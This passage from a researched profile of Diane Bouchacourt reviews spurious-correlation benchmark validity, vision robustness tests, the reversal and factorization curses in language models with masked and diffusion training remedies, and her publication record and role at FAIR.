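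The table shows results for most of the benchmarks. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher number is better.

| Benchmark | Task | Possible shortcut | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Land or water | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
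| Citybirds | Type of bird | City or country | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Perceived gender | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Findings in chest X-rays | Race and gender | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Group identity mentioned | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
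| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object | Background | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animal or plant | Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation of sentences | Words such as "not" | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG failed all three tests. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants failed Convergent Validity, the latter as expected from its design. NICO++ had a K of −0.47, far below the 1.32 of Waterbirds. This difference helps explain why methods ranked so differently on the two, since spurious correlation is a large part of the difficulty in Waterbirds but not in NICO++.

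Some of these verdicts are close. On Discriminative Power, ImageNetBG fails with a spread of 2.16, while Animals vs. Plants passes with 2.96. The case against MultiNLI is also weaker than it looks, because the paper says that K values from language models and image models are not comparable, and only one other benchmark in the table uses text. The paper does not blame MultiNLI's creators, who designed it for a different purpose.

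Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. In a trial on eight datasets, this approach gave the best result or tied for best on five. Its advantage over choosing the method with the best average across all benchmarks was never much more than 2 percentage points, and on MetaShift it did 3.6 points worse. Four methods did consistently well across benchmarks: GroupDRO, CRT, ReWeight and ReSample.

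The authors acknowledge that their tests need group labels, and K became less reliable when they introduced errors into those labels. Outliers can also distort a standard deviation, so passing a test does not prove that a benchmark has the property the test is meant to detect. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its gender labels could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

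Dollar Street also had a low K, which suggests that methods designed for spurious correlations may do little to reduce the gaps between regions. The choice among the recommended methods changed worst-group accuracy there by less than one point.

### Robustness in 2026

The models in these studies are now several generations old. Newer tests mostly measure general perception rather than accuracy by income or region, so it is unclear how much of the Dollar Street gap remains. These newer tests show that vision is still less reliable than models' other abilities.

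Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these figures probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use.

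Models are particularly weak at counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), their counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall scores rose. But current models do better than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about where objects are. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%, although they answered different sets of questions.

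## Language models and the current role at Meta, 2023 to 2026

Bouchacourt's first step towards language models was *Birth of a Transformer*, on which she was the third of five authors. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to predict the next letter of artificial text. Most letters followed fixed statistics taken from Shakespeare, but a few had a partner letter that changed with every sequence, so the model had to find the partner in the preceding text. The models learned the fixed statistics first and later developed an "induction head", a mechanism that finds an earlier appearance of the current letter and copies the letter that followed it. *Birth of a Transformer* describes a model's weights as memories that link inputs to outputs.

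### The reversal curse

Such a link may work in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a language model fails to recall a fact when asked about it in the reverse of the order used in training. For example, if every training sentence about Paris and France puts Paris first, as in "Paris is the capital of France", the model can learn to name the country when asked about Paris, but not the capital when asked about France.

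Large models have no trouble with this question, since ordinary text mentions Paris and France in both orders. The problem arises with facts that the training data give in only one order. For example, a model might memorize a database in which each footballer's name comes before his nationality and position. If a user asks for a player of a certain nationality, the model may invent one. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that strong models can often reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Models have difficulty when they must recall the fact from training.

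### The factorization curse

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the way language models are trained. Ouail Kitouni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the work at Meta, with five co-authors from FAIR, including Bouchacourt and Ibrahim.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In standard training, it predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text of two tokens, x₁ and x₂, probability theory allows two ways of writing the probability of the whole:

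p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Each way of splitting up the whole is a factorization. Left-to-right training uses only the first one and maximizes

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)

The term p(x₁ | x₂), which is needed to answer a reversed question, does not appear. Suppose the training data consist of "Paris France" and "Rome Italy", equally often. The model learns that a text begins with "Paris" half the time and that "France" always follows "Paris". Together with the corresponding probabilities for Rome, this implies that the word paired with "France" is always "Paris". But a neural network that receives "France" as input computes its output without making this inference, and no training example showed what that output should be.

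Kitouni and colleagues say that a model has the factorization curse, of which the reversal curse is one case, if the probability it gives a text changes with the order in which it predicts the tokens. Three tokens have 6 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, but standard training covers only one.

### Why reversed text is not enough

An obvious remedy is to train on every text both forwards and backwards, which works for single tokens but fails for longer names. If each word is one token, "Marie Curie discovered radium" becomes "radium discovered Curie Marie" when reversed. From this the model learns to produce "Curie" after "radium discovered", and "Marie" only after "Curie". To answer "Who discovered radium?", it must produce "Marie" first, and neither version of the text trains it to do that after seeing "radium".

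Reversing the order of the names while keeping each one intact would solve this, but someone would first have to find the names in the text.

Another option is masked training, in which the model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. BERT, a well-known example, hides about 15% of the tokens. At such a low rate, part of a long name usually stays visible and makes the rest easy to guess. The model also gets little training in producing a long answer from scratch.

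Kitouni and colleagues instead drew a new masking rate between 0% and 100% for each training example. Suppose a name has four tokens, a clue has one, and each token is hidden independently. A fixed rate of 15% hides the whole name and leaves the clue visible about once in 2,300 examples, while a random rate does so once in 30.

For two tokens, random-rate training maximizes the average over both orders:

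½ [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)] + ½ [log p(x₂) + log p(x₁ | x₂)]

The objective now includes the missing term. This is also true for longer texts, where the method averages over all possible orders without anyone having to identify the names.

### Three tests of recall

The first test used artificial key-value pairs, with each key and value made of several tokens that appeared nowhere else. The models trained on all the pairs and some of the questions about them, then answered new questions. Forward questions gave the key and asked for the value, while backward questions gave the value and asked for the key.

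The second test used biographies of 10,000 fictional people. The forward question asked for a person's date of birth, and the backward question gave the date and asked for the full name.

For the third, the researchers built WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages and a database of the facts in them. One passage states that the Italian financier Agostino Magliani was a native of Laurino. The forward question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and the backward question is "Who was born in Laurino?" The researchers trained the models on all the passages and 80% of the questions.

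The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, forward first and backward second. For fixed-rate masking, it shows the best of the three rates tested.

| Test | Left-to-right | Left-to-right, with reversed text added | Fixed-rate masking | Random-rate masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 27 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| Fictional biographies | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 8 / 8 | 100 / 68 |
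| WikiReversal | 14 / 4.3 | – | 3.4 / 2.7 | 11 / 7.9 |

A model could pass the first test by wrongly assuming that every relation works both ways. Alice may like Bob, for example, without Bob liking Alice. The researchers therefore added a test with chains of three items, where a model that swapped the two sides would give wrong answers. Models trained on text with whole names reversed made this error 44% of the time, unless special tokens marked the reversed text. Models trained with random-rate masking made no such errors and scored 100% in both directions.

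The method also helped with a simple planning task, in which several paths start at one point and the model must choose the one that ends at a given destination. The first step is the hard part because it requires looking ahead. Models trained left to right scored 50%, no better than choosing a path at random, while those trained with random-rate masking scored 100%.

The WikiReversal results are much weaker. Random-rate masking nearly doubled backward accuracy but lowered forward accuracy, so the average over both directions hardly changed, at 9.5% against 9.2%. The authors do not count this as a success and suspect that the task needs larger models. In another version of the test, random-rate masking reached 66% forward and 46% backward, while left-to-right training reached 28% and 6.2%. But in that version the training questions could include the mirror image of a test question, which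 gave the model another chance to learn the fact.

### Costs and limits

Predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting the next token. On the biographies, forward accuracy reached 100% early, but backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps. On WikiReversal, both were still rising after 300,000 steps. The paper suggests starting with next-token prediction and gradually making the task harder.

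*The Factorization Curse* states in its abstract that scale cannot solve the problem, but the evidence is thin. The largest model tested was Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters on WikiReversal, and the model scored 21% forward and 5.2% backward. Its backward score was about the same at the start of this training, so it seems to have learned almost nothing in that direction. This result is a useful warning for companies that adapt a model to their own documents, but it does not show what happens as models grow.

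### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models are also trained with random-rate masking. They begin with an answer in which every token is hidden and fill it in over several steps, in any order. In February 2025, Nie, Zhu and colleagues introduced one called LLaDA in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. With 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens of training text, it was a far larger test of random-rate masking than Kitouni's models, which had about 100 million parameters.

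One test was to complete poems. Given a line, LLaDA produced the next one correctly 48.8% of the time and the previous one 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o, a left-to-right model from OpenAI, scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA was better at producing the previous line, and its two scores were much closer together, in large part because it was worse at producing the next line.

Diffusion models still have the problem to some degree. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B". The model then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.7% and "Whose parent is B?" only 24.9%.

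The model had trouble with new wording as well as with the new direction. It correctly answered only 24.5% of questions like "Whose child is A?", even though these go from A to B, as the training statements did. He and colleagues also found that 27% of errors involved broken-up names, and proposed hiding whole names and adding some reversed facts to the training data. In their comparison on parents and children, the full method raised the two backward scores only to 49.8% and 26.3%.

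### What the model stores

Jeon and colleagues supply a missing part of the 2024 explanation. Masking "A" in "A is B" teaches the model to recover A when B is to the right of the mask. In the reversed question, "B is …", B is to the left of the blank, and the training objective alone does not explain why the model can still apply what it learned.

In a Transformer with a single layer, the support that B gives to the answer A is a product:

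support = α · Y

Y measures how strongly B points to A, and α measures how much the model attends to B. In many current designs, position affects α but not Y. Forward training raises Y, and the model can then use the same Y to answer the reversed question if it still attends to B.

Jeon and colleagues tested this with pairs of letters that the model had only seen in one order. On reversed pairs, the diffusion model scored between 34% and 56%, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model scored 0%. The score depended heavily on how the model encoded position. With ten-token sequences, the usual method scored 43%, a method that lets position affect Y scored 12%, and one that keeps attention more similar in both directions scored almost 100%. The proofs cover only the one-layer model, but LLaDA showed the same signs during training.

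Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found evidence in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that a model that passes these tests has learned two separate facts rather than one. They compared next-token training with two kinds of masked training on four sets of invented facts. Models trained on next-token prediction still scored close to 0% on reversed questions. On facts about fictional celebrities, a BERT model scored 86%, and a left-to-right model that received a masked copy of each text before the full one scored 45%.

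The researchers then changed the masking so that the models never had to predict the first name in a fact. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. Even in the successful models, the internal representation of a fact stayed far from that of its reverse. Using a simple classifier, the researchers found no consistent step leading from one to the other, though a more complicated link could still exist.

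The two studies are compatible. The value Y in Jeon's analysis is a link from B to A, which masked training creates in addition to the link from A to B. Both results support the central claim of *The Factorization Curse*, that a model must be trained to predict A from B, but they also suggest that such training adds a second memory without teaching the model the general relation.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a matching negative result for left-to-right models. Under simplifying assumptions, a model trained only on forward facts scores the correct answer to a reversed question no higher than any wrong one. So the curse remains for facts that appear in only one order in the training data. The experiments by He, Jeon, Coda-Forno and their colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and do not show how often the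 curse affects the leading models of 2026 in ordinary use.

### Publications and co-authors

dblp lists 35 different works by Bouchacourt, including the thesis, if a preprint and its published version count as one. The table sorts them by the year in which each first appeared.

| Years | Works | With Baroni | With Morcos | With Ibrahim | Bouchacourt first author | Bouchacourt last author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
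| 2015–2017 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2018–2020 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021–2022 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023–2024 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

Bouchacourt last published with Baroni in 2020 and first published with Ibrahim in 2021. Ibrahim is also an author on all four of her papers with Morcos, and on all of the 13 works from 2023 and 2024 except *Birth of a Transformer* and the study of spurious correlation benchmarks.

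Bouchacourt has not been first author since 2021. She was listed last five times from 2020 to 2024, a position that in machine learning often goes to the senior researcher who guided the project. In 15 of the 18 works since 2022, her name is in the middle, so readers can infer little about her contribution from the author order.

### Current role and public statements

The most recent confirmation of Bouchacourt's role is a September 2025 copy of her homepage, which lists her as a research scientist at FAIR in Montreal. FAIR opened the Montreal laboratory in September 2017 with a special focus on dialogue systems and reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, according to *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal* (LeCun, 2017). A 2019 paper places Bouchacourt in Paris, so she must have changed offices later.

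As of July 2026, the most recent paper in ML Anthology's *Bouchacourt, Diane*, a list of machine learning publications, was on learning representations from the similarities between examples. It first appeared in 2024 and was published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

Joelle Pineau, the Meta vice-president in charge of FAIR, announced in April 2025 that she would leave on May 30. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta* that Meta did not directly answer questions about a successor. Pineau is a professor at McGill University in Montreal, according to University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*.

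Bouchacourt's clearest public statement about the shortcomings of AI is also on her homepage, where she writes that her research aims to give the best models the ability to generalize to natural variations of the world, "a skill they currently crucially lack". She wants to apply disentanglement and equivariance to models that learn without human labels, including models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. Equivariance means that a representation changes predictably when the input does, for instance when an object turns. The statement is at least a year old and does not refer to particular models, so it is not an assessment of the models of late 2026.

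Bouchacourt's homepage and the other sources on her career contain no statement by her on AI risk, alignment or governance. Her papers on robustness, fairness and recall address technical failures and are not evidence of a position on those wider questions.
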